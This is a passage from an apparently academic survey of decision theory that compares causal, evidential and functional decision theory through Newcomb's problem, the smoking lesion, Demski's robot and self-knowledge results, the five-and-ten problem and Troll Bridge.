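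All of these give the usual one-boxing figures in Newcomb's problem, but they can differ on what else changes along with the decision. Suppose that rich families bring up their children to take one box and poor families bring up theirs to take both. An intervention on the agent's decision rule cuts the causal arrow from her upbringing to that rule, so her parents stay as they were. A change that reaches back before the act has no such limit. If she would have taken both boxes only with a different upbringing, she would also have inherited less, and the lost inheritance would count against taking both boxes. That would repeat the mistake that functional decision theorists find in EDT. Leong or Taylor could answer that we should make the smallest change that produces the other decision, for instance by altering her character and keeping her parents. But then we need a way to tell which change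 is smallest, and Lewis's account of counterfactuals faced much the same problem.

The twin case raises a related difficulty for the idea that a different act means different code. Suppose two machines run identical programs. If a factory copied both programs from one master, it is natural to assume that a change to the first machine's code would have come from the master and so changed the second machine's code too. If two programmers happened to write the same code independently, it is natural to assume that only the first machine's code would have changed. On this view, the machine should cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. With the node F, it cooperates in both, because the two machines compute the same function however they came to do so.

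### Changing the theory an agent follows

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) adds a node one level higher up, for the decision theory the agent follows. The model has separate nodes for her beliefs about her situation and for the other things a predictor might use, such as her age, sex and education. If the predictor can detect signs of her decision theory, perhaps in her eye movements, body language or brain activity, an arrow runs from it to the prediction.

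Sjölander then imagines a policymaker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, and asks which theory would make people richest on average. Followers of CDT take both boxes, while followers of EDT take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the increase in the chance of a two-box prediction if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT.

Average payoff under CDT − average payoff under EDT = x − zΔ

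With the usual payoffs, CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor expects 95% of people to two-box when everyone follows CDT and 5% when everyone follows EDT, Δ is 0.9 and the EDT population averages $899,000 more per person. If the predictor uses only age and education, Δ is zero and the CDT population averages $1,000 more per person.

This adds to the usual statement of Newcomb's problem a distinction between how often the predictor has been right and how the predictions would respond to a change in people's reasoning. Both predictors might have the same record, but the one who relies on age and education would no longer be as accurate once a policymaker changed how people decide.

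The new node doesn't alter CDT's advice. In Sjölander's model, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes even when her theory completely determines the prediction, because her act still doesn't determine it. Followers of "personal decision theory", Sjölander's own proposal, also take both boxes. On this theory, each agent maximises her own counterfactual payoff and ignores the population average. (One sentence in the paper says that followers of CDT or EDT take both boxes, but the equation that sentence introduces is about CDT and personal decision theory.) Sjölander also assumes that the predictor treats any two theories alike if they prescribe the same act to everyone, so any theory that always prescribes one box does exactly as well as EDT.

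A two-boxer can accept all of these results. The policymaker acts before the predictor does, so choosing a theory for the population is like signing the early promise. Sjölander's comparison is about which theory to teach, and it favours one-boxing theories whenever the predictor can detect them. The two sides still disagree about whether a person in front of the boxes should choose as though she were setting policy for her past self.

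### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Neal's August 2026 paper keeps the intervention on the act and looks more closely at how the predictor works. Neal recommends taking both boxes against a predictor who uses categories, but one box against a predictor who simulates the participant's thoughts, because she might be the simulation herself. Taking one box costs her $1,000 if she is real, but puts $1,000,000 in the real person's box if she is the simulation. With a credence of 1/2 in each, she calculates the advantage of taking one box as follows.

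0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

This calculation is causal and doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, but it does require the simulated person to care what the real one receives. If she didn't care, she should choose as though she were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who can never rule out being the real person.

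The problem is usually stated with the predictor's accuracy, often 99%, but not its method. Neal holds that this is too little information to determine an answer. The author of the problem also can't choose the accuracy and the method independently, because some accuracy figures are possible only with certain methods. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a human being would need a simulation, since a choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks.

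Sometimes even moderate accuracy would require a simulation. In Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing, and the other box is always empty. After choosing, the participant must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A causal decision theorist who plans both steps together intends to bet against the predictor, but she wavers between taking one box and taking two, because whichever plan she leans towards, the other starts to look better. What she finally does depends on stray thoughts that no set of categories could capture, so Neal concludes that nobody could predict her with 80% accuracy by ordinary means. If the predictor does simulate her, she can settle on taking one box and betting that the prediction was right, which is worth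 nearly $125. If Neal is right, an author who stipulates 80% accuracy and a predictor who uses ordinary means has described a situation that can't occur.

Neal's causal reasoning gives the same advice as FDT about both of the main predictors without the extra node, but the two disagree if the predictor runs a very accurate model that isn't conscious. Neal would treat this predictor like one who uses categories and take both boxes, because a conscious participant then knows that she isn't the model. A functional decision theorist would take one box, because the model computes what she computes, whether or not it is conscious.

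Neal also tries to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are in effect one person who must make a single choice. Suppose that the predictor runs three simulations and predicts whatever the majority choose, and that all four participants take one box with probability p. The real participant's expected payoff peaks at eight cents over $1,000,000, when p is about 0.99983. The gain comes from the rare occasions when the real participant takes both boxes and at least two of the simulations take one, so the example shows that their choices can differ. But this isn't an objection to FDT, because Neal finds the best p by changing it for all four participants at once, and a functional decision theorist would do the same if her procedure output a probability.

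### When the new counterfactual contradicts what the agent can see

Schwarz (2018) thinks FDT gives plainly bad advice in some cases. In one, a person is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make her miserable. She believes her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose she values never having existed at 0, a miserable life with children at 10, and a life without children at 50. If she is sure her father used the same procedure, she reasons that had it concluded against having children, he would have had none and she wouldn't exist. So she compares 10 with 0 and has children. But she does exist, and she could have a life worth 50 by remaining childless.

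Schwarz also objects to FDT's verdict on blackmail. A victim would lose less by paying than by being exposed, but under FDT she should refuse, because blackmailers leave alone the people they expect to refuse. Schwarz objects that this doesn't help someone who is already being blackmailed. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes works the same way. Neal notes that Yudkowsky and Soares would take only one box even when they can see inside both. An agent who sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other leaves the $1,000, on the grounds that if she were to take it, the million-dollar box would be empty.

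Functional decision theorists reply that these cases look bad only because they begin after the benefit has arrived. People who would take both transparent boxes seldom see a full one, and people who pay blackmailers get blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that such problems merely reward irrational people. They agree that a problem would be unfair if it rewarded agents for using a particular theory, such as one that always picks the alphabetically first act. But Newcomb's predictor rewards a predicted act, which anyone can perform, whatever their theory. Schwarz would answer that this shows why it is good to be the sort of person who refuses blackmail or takes one box, but that a decision theory should specify what to do in the situation one is actually in.

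I think the objection is much stronger in these cases than in the original problem. There, the agent can't see into the opaque box, so nothing she knows conflicts with the thought that it would be empty if she took both boxes. The woman deciding about children knows that she exists, just as Fred on the roof could see that there was no net. Yet to accept her new counterfactual, she has to treat her existence as still depending on her choice.

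One could move the intervention only when the agent doesn't know what the prediction was. She would then take one box when the larger box is opaque and both when it is transparent. But she expects about $1,000,000 when the box is opaque, and only $1,000 if the predictor knows that she will look first and take both boxes when she finds the money. So she would pay a great deal for a blindfold, even though looking would give her only true information, while an agent who follows FDT would have no use for one.

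### Which procedure the agent shares

All of this assumes that we can tell when the agent and the predictor's model are using the same procedure. We can for a program on a digital computer because, as Neal points out, a predictor could copy an artificial participant exactly and run the copy on a faster machine in an identical artificial environment. Nobody can copy a human being this way, and the predictor's model will leave out details such as a headache or a broken pencil. The person and the model therefore compute the same function only if we describe their reasoning coarsely enough, and FDT has no rule for how coarse the description should be.

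This often makes no practical difference, because the chance that the prediction would follow the agent's procedure only has to exceed the ratio of the small sum to the large one. That ratio is 0.001 for $1,000 and $1,000,000, but 0.1 for the $1 and $10 in Demski's repeated game, where a rough idea of "the same procedure" may no longer be good enough.

The trouble is worse when the predictor relies on a psychological profile. The table shows what moving the intervention implies for several sources of information.

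| What the predictor used | Would it have been different if the agent's reasoning had come out the other way? | Recommended act |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed simulation of her deliberation | Almost certainly | One box |
| Her answer to a question about Newcomb's problem | Probably, if she gave it by the same reasoning | One box |
| Her choices in earlier prisoner's dilemmas | Perhaps | Unclear |
| Her bowling scores | No | Both boxes |

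The third row comes from a real experiment. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had 40 people play a series of prisoner's dilemmas and then offered them a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem. The participants read that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted this one, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but the researchers found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier choices would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people. Suppose a predictor had used that rule, and a participant's reasoning about the boxes had come out differently. She would also have played the earlier games differently if "her reasoning" means a general habit of cooperating with people like herself, but not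 if it means the particular thoughts she had about the boxes.

In Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, FDT's advice can reverse depending on what the act is taken to determine. The predictor estimates from a sample what share of people would take one box. If the share is above half, the predictor fills every participant's opaque box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Two-boxers therefore always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population. CDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT recommends taking one if the participant regards herself as typical and doesn't know which choice is more common.

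Suppose that 80% of the population would take one box, although the participant doesn't know this. These one-boxers include everyone who shares her general approach, who make up 70% of the population, and 10% of the population reason exactly as she does within that group. If the exact reasoning had led to taking both boxes, 70% of the population would still take one, so the box would still be full and she would gain $1,000. If the general approach had led to taking both boxes, only 10% would take one, and her box would be empty. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes if her procedure is described narrowly and one box if it is described broadly. Both descriptions are true of her, and the mechanism that the author stipulated gives no reason to prefer either.

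## The smoking lesion: whether the given correlation applies to the agent

Evidential decision theorists rank acts by conditional expectation alone, so they don't have to settle which procedure an agent shares with a predictor. The smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980), is the standard argument against ranking acts this way.

In the imaginary world of the problem, a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. The agent can't observe whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

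Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how many people have the lesion or how many of them smoke, so the figures in this table are invented. They describe 1,000 people, on the assumption that the lesion produces a craving and that only the craving affects whether people smoke.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion and craving | 405 | 45 |
| Lesion, no craving | 5 | 45 |
| Craving, no lesion | 45 | 5 |
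| Neither | 45 | 405 |

Of the 500 smokers, 410 have the lesion (82%). Of the 500 who abstain, 90 have it (18%). The chance of not getting cancer is therefore 0.82 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.99 = 0.1864 for smokers and 0.8136 for those who abstain.

E(U | smoke) = 0.1864 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $187,400

E(U | abstain) = 0.8136 × $1,000,000 = $813,600

Half of all these people have the lesion, and smoking doesn't change who has it, so a causal decision theorist assigns a 50% chance of avoiding cancer to both smoking and not smoking.

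E(U | do(smoke)) = $501,000

E(U | do(abstain)) = $500,000

The problem implies that the agent's risk of cancer would be the same whether or not she smoked. A reader who replaces this counterfactual with the conditional probabilities will abstain and lose $1,000 without reducing their risk of death.

People who abstain are better off on average, as one-boxers are in Newcomb's problem. But if a policymaker like Sjölander's persuaded everyone to abstain, 500 people would still have the lesion, and the average payoff would fall from $500,500 to $500,000. Causal theorists argue that abstaining is clearly irrational, and that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is irrational for the same reason. Functional decision theorists avoid this conclusion by recommending both smoking and taking one box, because a lesion, unlike Newcomb's predictor, contains no model of anyone's reasoning. Evidential theorists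 can't appeal to that difference, so many instead deny that EDT recommends abstaining.

### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells developed this reply in the 1980s. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", the agent can notice the craving before she chooses. She should then use the figures for people who have it. In the table, 405 of the 450 people with the craving who smoke have the lesion, as do 45 of the 50 who abstain, so the rate is 90% in both groups. Once she knows about her craving, she learns nothing more about the lesion from whether she smokes.

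E(U | smoke, craving) = 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000

E(U | abstain, craving) = 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $108,000

So under EDT, she should smoke. The craving is bad news, but she has already had it and can't undo it by abstaining. If she notices no craving, her chance of having the lesion is 10% whatever she does, and smoking is again better by $1,000. Vassend (2022) points out in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that the craving lies on the path from the lesion to smoking in a causal graph. Conditioning on the craving therefore removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, just as conditioning on the lesion would.

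A more general version doesn't require a craving. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists its main premises, which are that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, that she knows this, and that she is sufficiently aware of all three, perhaps because she has watched her own deliberation. The lesion could then affect her choice only through something she knows about. In a version that Sobel discusses, the agent works out what EDT recommends and tentatively leans towards an act. If she leans towards abstaining, she now knows this about herself, so actually abstaining would give her no further evidence that she lacks the lesion. When she recalculates, smoking is better by $1,000.

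This may not happen quickly enough. An agent who revises her inclinations step by step might become sure that she will abstain while her act still seems to be evidence about the lesion. Philosophers have used models of deliberation to argue that the defence fails in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the defence works for some deliberative processes, given an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, though he describes his proposal as modest.

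An author can also try to block the defence by stipulating that the agent notices nothing, but this is hard to do. *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT* describes a version in which the lesion makes people enjoy smoking and nobody can test for it. But people can usually tell what they enjoy, so an agent who has tried a cigarette already has fairly good evidence about whether she has the lesion. The problem's author would have to add that the lesion affects her choice in some way she can't detect, and then it is less clear that she is choosing for reasons at all.

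### Whom the statistics describe

Even without a tickle, the 82% may be the wrong figure for the agent. In *tobytrem's Shortform*, tobytrem argues that we can't test a decision theory by putting one of its followers in this problem. A follower of CDT smokes whether or not she has the lesion. If she is unusual, the statistics describe people who choose differently from her, and if everyone is like her, everyone smokes and the statistics are false. Abram Demski makes the same criticism for EDT in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He calls the original problem ill-posed because it assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but people who follow EDT and believe the statistics would not smoke.

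Suppose everyone follows EDT, sees the correct statistics for their population, and occasionally does the opposite of what they intend, purely by accident. If everyone intended to abstain, the few who smoked would be no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion. Smoking would then be better by $1,000, so people would start to smoke. If everyone intended to smoke, the few who abstained would be no less likely than anyone else to have the lesion, so smoking would still be better by $1,000 and nobody would have a reason to change. An informed population of evidential theorists can therefore settle on smoking, as causal theorists do.

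One reply is that a decision theory should advise everyone, including people who have never heard of it. Most people in the table smoke or abstain from habit and inclination. If one of them asks an evidential theorist for advice, the correlation that applies to her depends on how she will respond. If she will do whatever the adviser recommends, her smoking is evidence only of what the adviser recommended. But if the lesion affects whether she listens, her smoking is still evidence that she has it, and an adviser who follows EDT may have to tell her to abstain. The objection to EDT still holds for such a person, as long as she can't detect the lesion's influence. Causal theorists who raise the objection therefore need to assume imperfect agents like her, as Demski noted in defending his Dutch book.

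The EDT formula uses whatever probabilities we enter. If we enter 82% and 18%, it recommends abstaining. This shows that the formula gives bad advice to someone with those credences, but it doesn't show that a reasonable person in the story would have them.

Causal theorists can also defend themselves by doubting that the correlation applies to the agent. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* changes the story so that a gene makes people smoke and also makes smoking cause cancer in them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one person in 10,000 has the gene, that smoking kills everyone who has it, and that 90% of smokers have it. A causal theorist calculates the expected loss from smoking as 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100, which is less than the $1,000 she gains, so she smokes. Yet 90% of smokers die of it. She can answer that those smokers smoked because of the gene, while she smokes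 because of a calculation that she would have made even without it. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and only one smoker in 10,000 would have the gene.

### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski tries to repair the problem so that the correlation still holds when the agents follow EDT or CDT. He imagines equal numbers of two types of robot: smoke-lovers, which value smoking at 10, and others, which value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values being destroyed at −100.

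A robot's decision module stores the robot's desires and uses them to rank acts. A separate module stores its beliefs, but has no information about those desires and no access to the decision module's processing. The robot can therefore learn its type only from what it does, so the tickle defence is unavailable.

Suppose that random exploration makes every robot smoke at least 1% of the time, and that robots that aren't smoke-lovers have no reason to smoke more often. If smoke-lovers also smoked only 1% of the time, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type, and they would prefer smoking by 10. If they nearly always smoked, any robot that smoked would be almost certain that the hunter was coming for it, and smoke-lovers would prefer to abstain. Evidential smoke-lovers therefore smoke at a rate between these extremes. A commenter calculated that in equilibrium, with equal numbers of each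 type, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 times as often as the others. About 60% of the robots that smoke are then smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of those that abstain.

E(U | smoke) = 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50

E(U | abstain) = −0.5 × 100 = −50

E(U | do(smoke)) = 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40

Evidential smoke-lovers therefore abstain about 98.5% of the time. They give up 10 each time, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Causal smoke-lovers value abstaining at −50 too, so they smoke. Demski adds that choosing a policy in advance wouldn't help the evidential robots, because there is no useful earlier point at which they would know less. The commenter also found that smoke-lovers smoke much more often if they make up over 90% of all robots. At 95%, they smoke about 53% of the time, because abstaining then gives them little reassurance.

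Johannes Treutlein answered with a case in which the same ignorance harms causal robots. Every robot gets 0 from abstaining. A smoke-lover that smokes gets 10 if the hunter will destroy it, but −90 if it survives, because it later becomes terribly ill. Other robots get −100 from smoking. A causal smoke-lover gives each type a credence of one half and values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so it values smoking at about 10 and smokes. This is the better choice, since the hunter will destroy every smoke-lover.

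Another commenter defended the causal robot with a story about a sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones. The commenter argued that someone who doesn't know which she is, and who lives among mostly evil people, should leave the sword alone. A warm glow at the thought of wielding it would be extra evidence about which she is, but the robots can't have such feelings. Treutlein's own diagnosis is more persuasive. The robot's calculation multiplies the probability that it is not a smoke-lover by the payoff that a smoke-lover would assign to that case. The decision module has information that the beliefs lack, and both examples depend on this mismatch. If a robot instead averaged over what each type would want, both types would calculate the same values and choose the same act, so the act would not be evidence of the robot's type.

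Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed and would like an example that doesn't depend on bad design. But he thinks they are a reasonable model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. For such an agent, CDT and EDT really do conflict, though Treutlein's case shows that CDT doesn't always do better.

### An agent that knows its own plan

Demski later proved that CDT and EDT agree if an agent knows enough about itself. The agent's plan gives each act a probability, and a random device then selects the act. The agent knows the plan, and nothing else influences the act. Every act has at least a small minimum probability, so conditional expectations are always defined, and only an act with the highest expectation may have more.

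The lesion can influence the agent's act only through the plan. The agent already knows the plan, so it learns nothing about the lesion from which act the device selected.

P(lesion | act, plan) = P(lesion | plan) = P(lesion | do(act), plan)

The same holds for anything else that affects the act only through the plan. Conditional and counterfactual expectations are therefore equal for every act, so the same plans are acceptable under both theories. In the smoking lesion, an agent following either theory plans to smoke. This resembles the tickle defence, except that the agent needs to know only its plan, not what produced it.

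By the same reasoning, both theories recommend taking two boxes if Newcomb's predictor knows no more than the agent. For example, the predictor might know the agent's plan but be unable to foresee the random device's result, so he predicts the more likely act.

| Plan | Opaque box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box with probability 0.99 | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
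| Both boxes with probability 0.99 | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Under either plan, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, even by the evidential calculation. An evidential agent therefore can't keep to the first plan once it knows it has that plan. It settles on the second and usually gets $1,000. Against a twin with a separate random device, it defects for the same reason.

The predictor is still right 99% of the time. It is wrong in every one of the rare rounds when the device selects one box, and right in all the others. Stating only that the predictor is right 99% of the time therefore doesn't ensure that EDT recommends one box. The predictor must also be right about most of the people who take one box, and with agents like this one, that would require foreseeing the random device. If the predictor can do that, the theorem no longer applies, and EDT recommends one box again.

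Demski thinks that better counterfactuals won't solve problems like this, but he doesn't conclude that agents should be content with $1,000. He thinks these problems call for other methods, such as choosing a policy before the prediction. He later became less optimistic about the general approach because his framework leaves out some important problems. The theorem also assumes that the agent has worked out its plan before it evaluates its acts, and people often haven't.

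### Leaving a computer alone

The tickle defence and Demski's theorem both make conditional probabilities agree with causal ones by conditioning on something between the common cause and the act. Vassend argues that this can't capture all causal reasoning. In his example, which involves no lesion or predictor, a computer usually works but sometimes freezes, and its owner knows nothing about repairs. She should leave it alone because doing so won't change how likely it is to work, while tampering will make it less likely to work.

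Let W be the claim that the computer works all week. The natural way to write these reasons as conditional probabilities is

P(W | leave alone) = P(W)

P(W | tamper) < P(W)

But P(W) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each act. If one of them equals the average and the other is lower, the average comes out too low. Suppose the computer freezes about once in three weeks, so that the owner gives W a probability of 2/3 if she leaves it alone. Suppose also, with invented figures, that tampering would reduce this to 1/3 and that there is a 10% chance she will tamper. Then

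P(W) = 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63

which is below 2/3. Conditioning on a common cause doesn't help, because the same averaging applies within each case. Vassend's proof doesn't require the owner to have credences about her own acts, only that some set of such credences would fit her other beliefs. A causal theorist avoids the contradiction by starting with a probability of 2/3 for the undisturbed computer and treating tampering as an intervention that changes it.

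Evidential theorists can answer that leaving the computer alone does make W more likely than it was before she decided, because it rules out tampering. EDT then recommends the right choice, since 2/3 is more than 1/3. Vassend objects that this makes her opinion about the computer depend on her opinion about what she will do, so she can't just set P(W) to match the computer's record. This seems a minor problem. If nobody tampered with the computer in the weeks she remembers, an evidential theorist can use its record as evidence of how it behaves when left alone. The example shows that evidential theorists must describe the owner's reasons differently, but not that EDT recommends a bad choice.

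His more important point for the smoking lesion is that if evidential theorists may use any conditional probabilities they like, they can set P(cancer | smoke) equal to P(cancer | do(smoke)) and agree with CDT without mentioning a tickle. For their answer to mean anything, they need evidence for the figure they put in place of the one given in the problem. The woman with the craving has such evidence. The problem's author can stipulate that 82% of smokers have the lesion. But if the rest of the table is right and she knows that she has the craving, her credence that she has the lesion should be 90% whether or not she smokes, and the author can't stipulate that it should be 82% if she smokes and 18% if she doesn't.

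## Where replacing counterfactuals with conditional probabilities fails

The simplest way to correct a stated counterfactual is to replace it with the agent's conditional expectation. This gives the right answer in matching pennies, and in the smoking lesion it does no harm to an agent who knows enough about herself. Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT, but they think the smoking lesion is unfair to evidential agents and advise philosophers to abandon that problem. They think other problems show more clearly what is wrong with conditional expectations.

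### Acts the agent is sure not to perform

Suppose an agent can take $1 or $100, and she is certain that she will take the $1. To calculate the conditional expectation of taking the $100 with the ratio formula, she would have to divide by her credence that she will take it, which is zero. Under the version of EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she ignores any act with zero credence, so she takes the $1. Wolfgang Spohn noted in 1977 that such extreme credences can lead an evidential agent to do anything, whatever else she knows.

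An evidential theorist can reply that nobody should be so certain, since there is always some chance that an accident will make the agent take the $100. The cosmic ray problem, also from Yudkowsky and Soares, includes such an accident. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent's brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If that happens, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes she takes the $1 unless a ray strikes her.

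E(U | take $100) = $100 − $1,000 = −$900

E(U | take $1) = $1

So she takes the $1, and her belief about herself is accurate. On the rare occasions when she takes the $100, a ray has struck her and she does lose $900. Both expectations are now defined, but the one for taking the $100 averages only over these freak accidents.

CDT and FDT intervene on the act instead of conditioning on it, and both recommend the $100. If r is the chance of a ray, taking the $100 is worth $100 − $1,000r and taking the $1 is worth $1 − $1,000r. Demski's theorem about agents who know their own plans doesn't apply to the evidential agent here, because it assumes that nothing except the plan influences the act, whereas the ray influences both the act and the hospital bill.

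An EDT agent can make this mistake but does not have to. If she believes that she normally takes the $100, she values taking the $1 at −$999, so she takes the $100, and her belief is also correct. But if she starts out believing that she normally takes the $1, she never sees evidence against that belief.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent that reasons by formal proof can make the same mistake without starting out certain of anything. Suppose it may take $5 or $10. It knows its own program and reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also rich enough to describe programs and proofs. The program looks for a proof of this statement, S:

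If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing.

The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. Each "if" is a material conditional, so it is true whenever its first part is false.

Suppose S has a proof. The agent then finds it and takes the $5. The first half of S is true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. So if S is provable, S is true. This doesn't yet show that S is provable. But by Löb's theorem (1955), if PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA can prove S.

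The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S".

1. Suppose L is provable. PA can then prove L, and can also prove that L is provable.
2. From these two results PA can prove S, so S is provable.
3. By assumption, if S is provable then S is true. So S is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L is provable, then S. This is L itself, so we have proved L.
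5. L is therefore provable, and S follows.

PA can carry out all of this, so the agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5. *Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski presenting results he credits to Eisenstat, calls such proofs spurious. The usual protection is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some act immediately takes it. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent never proves that it won't take an act, so it can't dismiss the $10 by proving that it won't take it. An agent with credences can similarly take any act to which it gives zero credence, which also ensures that it never has to divide by zero.

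### The proof that crossing is bad

In the problem of the troll's bridge, crossing safely pays 10, staying put pays 0, and an explosion pays −10. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In Demski's probabilistic version, the bad reason is that the chicken rule made it cross. The agent gives credence 1 to whatever it can prove, and it chooses as follows:

- If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses.
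- If its credence that it will stay is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if the two are equal.

We would expect this agent to cross. A consistent agent never gives crossing zero credence, so the troll has no reason to blow up the bridge. The agent can't be sure that it is consistent, because by Löb's theorem a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency. But a small doubt shouldn't stop it from crossing. If it gives an explosion a 1% chance, the expected value of crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

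Now let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". The agent can reason like this:

1. Suppose the agent can prove B.
2. Suppose also that it crosses.
3. Since it can prove B, crossing cannot have a conditional expectation above −10, and staying is worth 0. So it did not cross because crossing looked better.
4. It must therefore have crossed under the chicken rule.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
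6. So if the agent can prove B, then B is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove B.

The conditional expectation of crossing is therefore −10, and the agent stays. Because the agent doesn't cross, B is vacuously true, like the second half of S.

Demski points out that the proof still works if an explosion loses the agent only 0.000001, so the agent isn't weighing a small risk too heavily. It would give up 10 to avoid a negligible loss. The proof also works whatever the agent initially believes about its own consistency. He adds that a learning agent that uses logical induction could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 in each round, then find the proof and stop. He leaves out the details of that case, but if he is right, conditional expectations can lead an agent to disregard a long record of success.

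In an older version of the problem, the agent acts only on what it can prove, without using probabilities, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Demski criticises this agent for being certain that the bridge would explode, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't criticise it for staying, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe. The problem seems to go back to *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, which has a similar structure but no troll. There, one act yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and the other yields 5. The post argues that we should trust our intuition that what the agent can prove about an act may not be a real counterfactual consequence of it.

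Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistency plays the role of the lesion, because it would make both the agent cross the bridge and the troll attack. The tickle defence fails here, since the agent has no feeling or test that would assure it that it is consistent.

### Whether the agent is reasoning badly

Some readers of the post defended the agent. One pointed out that an onlooker who knows the agent's program and sees it start to cross should expect an explosion, because this agent would cross only if its reasoning had broken down. But the reader thought the agent shouldn't use the onlooker's conditional when deciding what to do. This is much like the distinction between conditioning and intervening, applied to an agent's beliefs about its own logic.

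Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. If she reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would play the rest badly, she will reject a winning move. Another reader replied that such caution makes sense for someone whose skill varies from day to day, and Demski agreed. He still objects to circular reasoning, where she thinks the move is poor only because she would play badly after it, and expects to play badly only because the move is poor. He isn't sure that the agent without probabilities reasons this way, but he thinks the agent with probabilities does, since it has no independent reason to be certain of disaster.

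A harder objection concerns what counts as a bad reason for crossing. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses despite having a proof that crossing is bad. A similar use of Löb's theorem then shows that crossing is bad for any agent that crosses only when crossing looks better, whatever its counterfactuals are based on. Demski answers that this version of the problem presupposes the disputed claim that a good counterfactual must agree with such proofs. He thinks the troll should punish only reasons that supporters of the theory being tested would themselves call bad. Crossing because of the chicken rule seems to be such a reason, since an evidential theorist includes the rule only to keep her calculations well defined, not to identify good acts. However, Demski reports that some supporters of proof-based decision theory consider the original problem unfair, because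 they think the agent is right to treat PA's consistency as depending on its act.

### Agreement in fact but not under every supposition

The argument fails if the agent chooses by counterfactual expectation and the counterfactual value of crossing can stay at 10. Suppose again that the agent can prove B. The conditional expectation of crossing falls to −10, but the agent may still expect to get 10 if it were to cross. It can then cross because it expects more from crossing, so step 3 fails. The troll leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets 10. We can no longer show that if the agent can prove B, then B is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

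Permissive CDT passes the test in this way because it hardly constrains counterfactuals. But it lets an agent's two expectations differ in ordinary situations, which exposes the agent to Demski's Dutch book. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes a middle course called restrictive counterfactual decision theory. The two expectations should agree in the agent's actual situation, but need not under every supposition the agent considers in a proof.

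| | Conditional value of crossing | Counterfactual value of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential agent, in fact | −10 | Not used |
| Demski's agent, supposing that it can prove B | −10 | 10 |
| Demski's agent, in fact | 10 | 10 |

Since the agent never finds a proof of B, its conditional expectation stays at 10. The two values differ only in a situation that never arises, so a bookie cannot exploit the difference.

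One objection is that the troll could count this difference as a bad reason, and blow up the bridge whenever an agent crosses with a counterfactual value above its conditional one. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who decides differently from an evidential agent. Since evidential agents don't cross, no one could collect the 10, and staying put would be the obvious choice.

His argument shows that an agent with these values could cross without contradiction, but not how an agent would come to have them. Demski says he hasn't concretely constructed such a theory. The constraints that bring the two expectations together must not let every proof about an act's payoff change the act's counterfactual value, because step 3 would then hold again.

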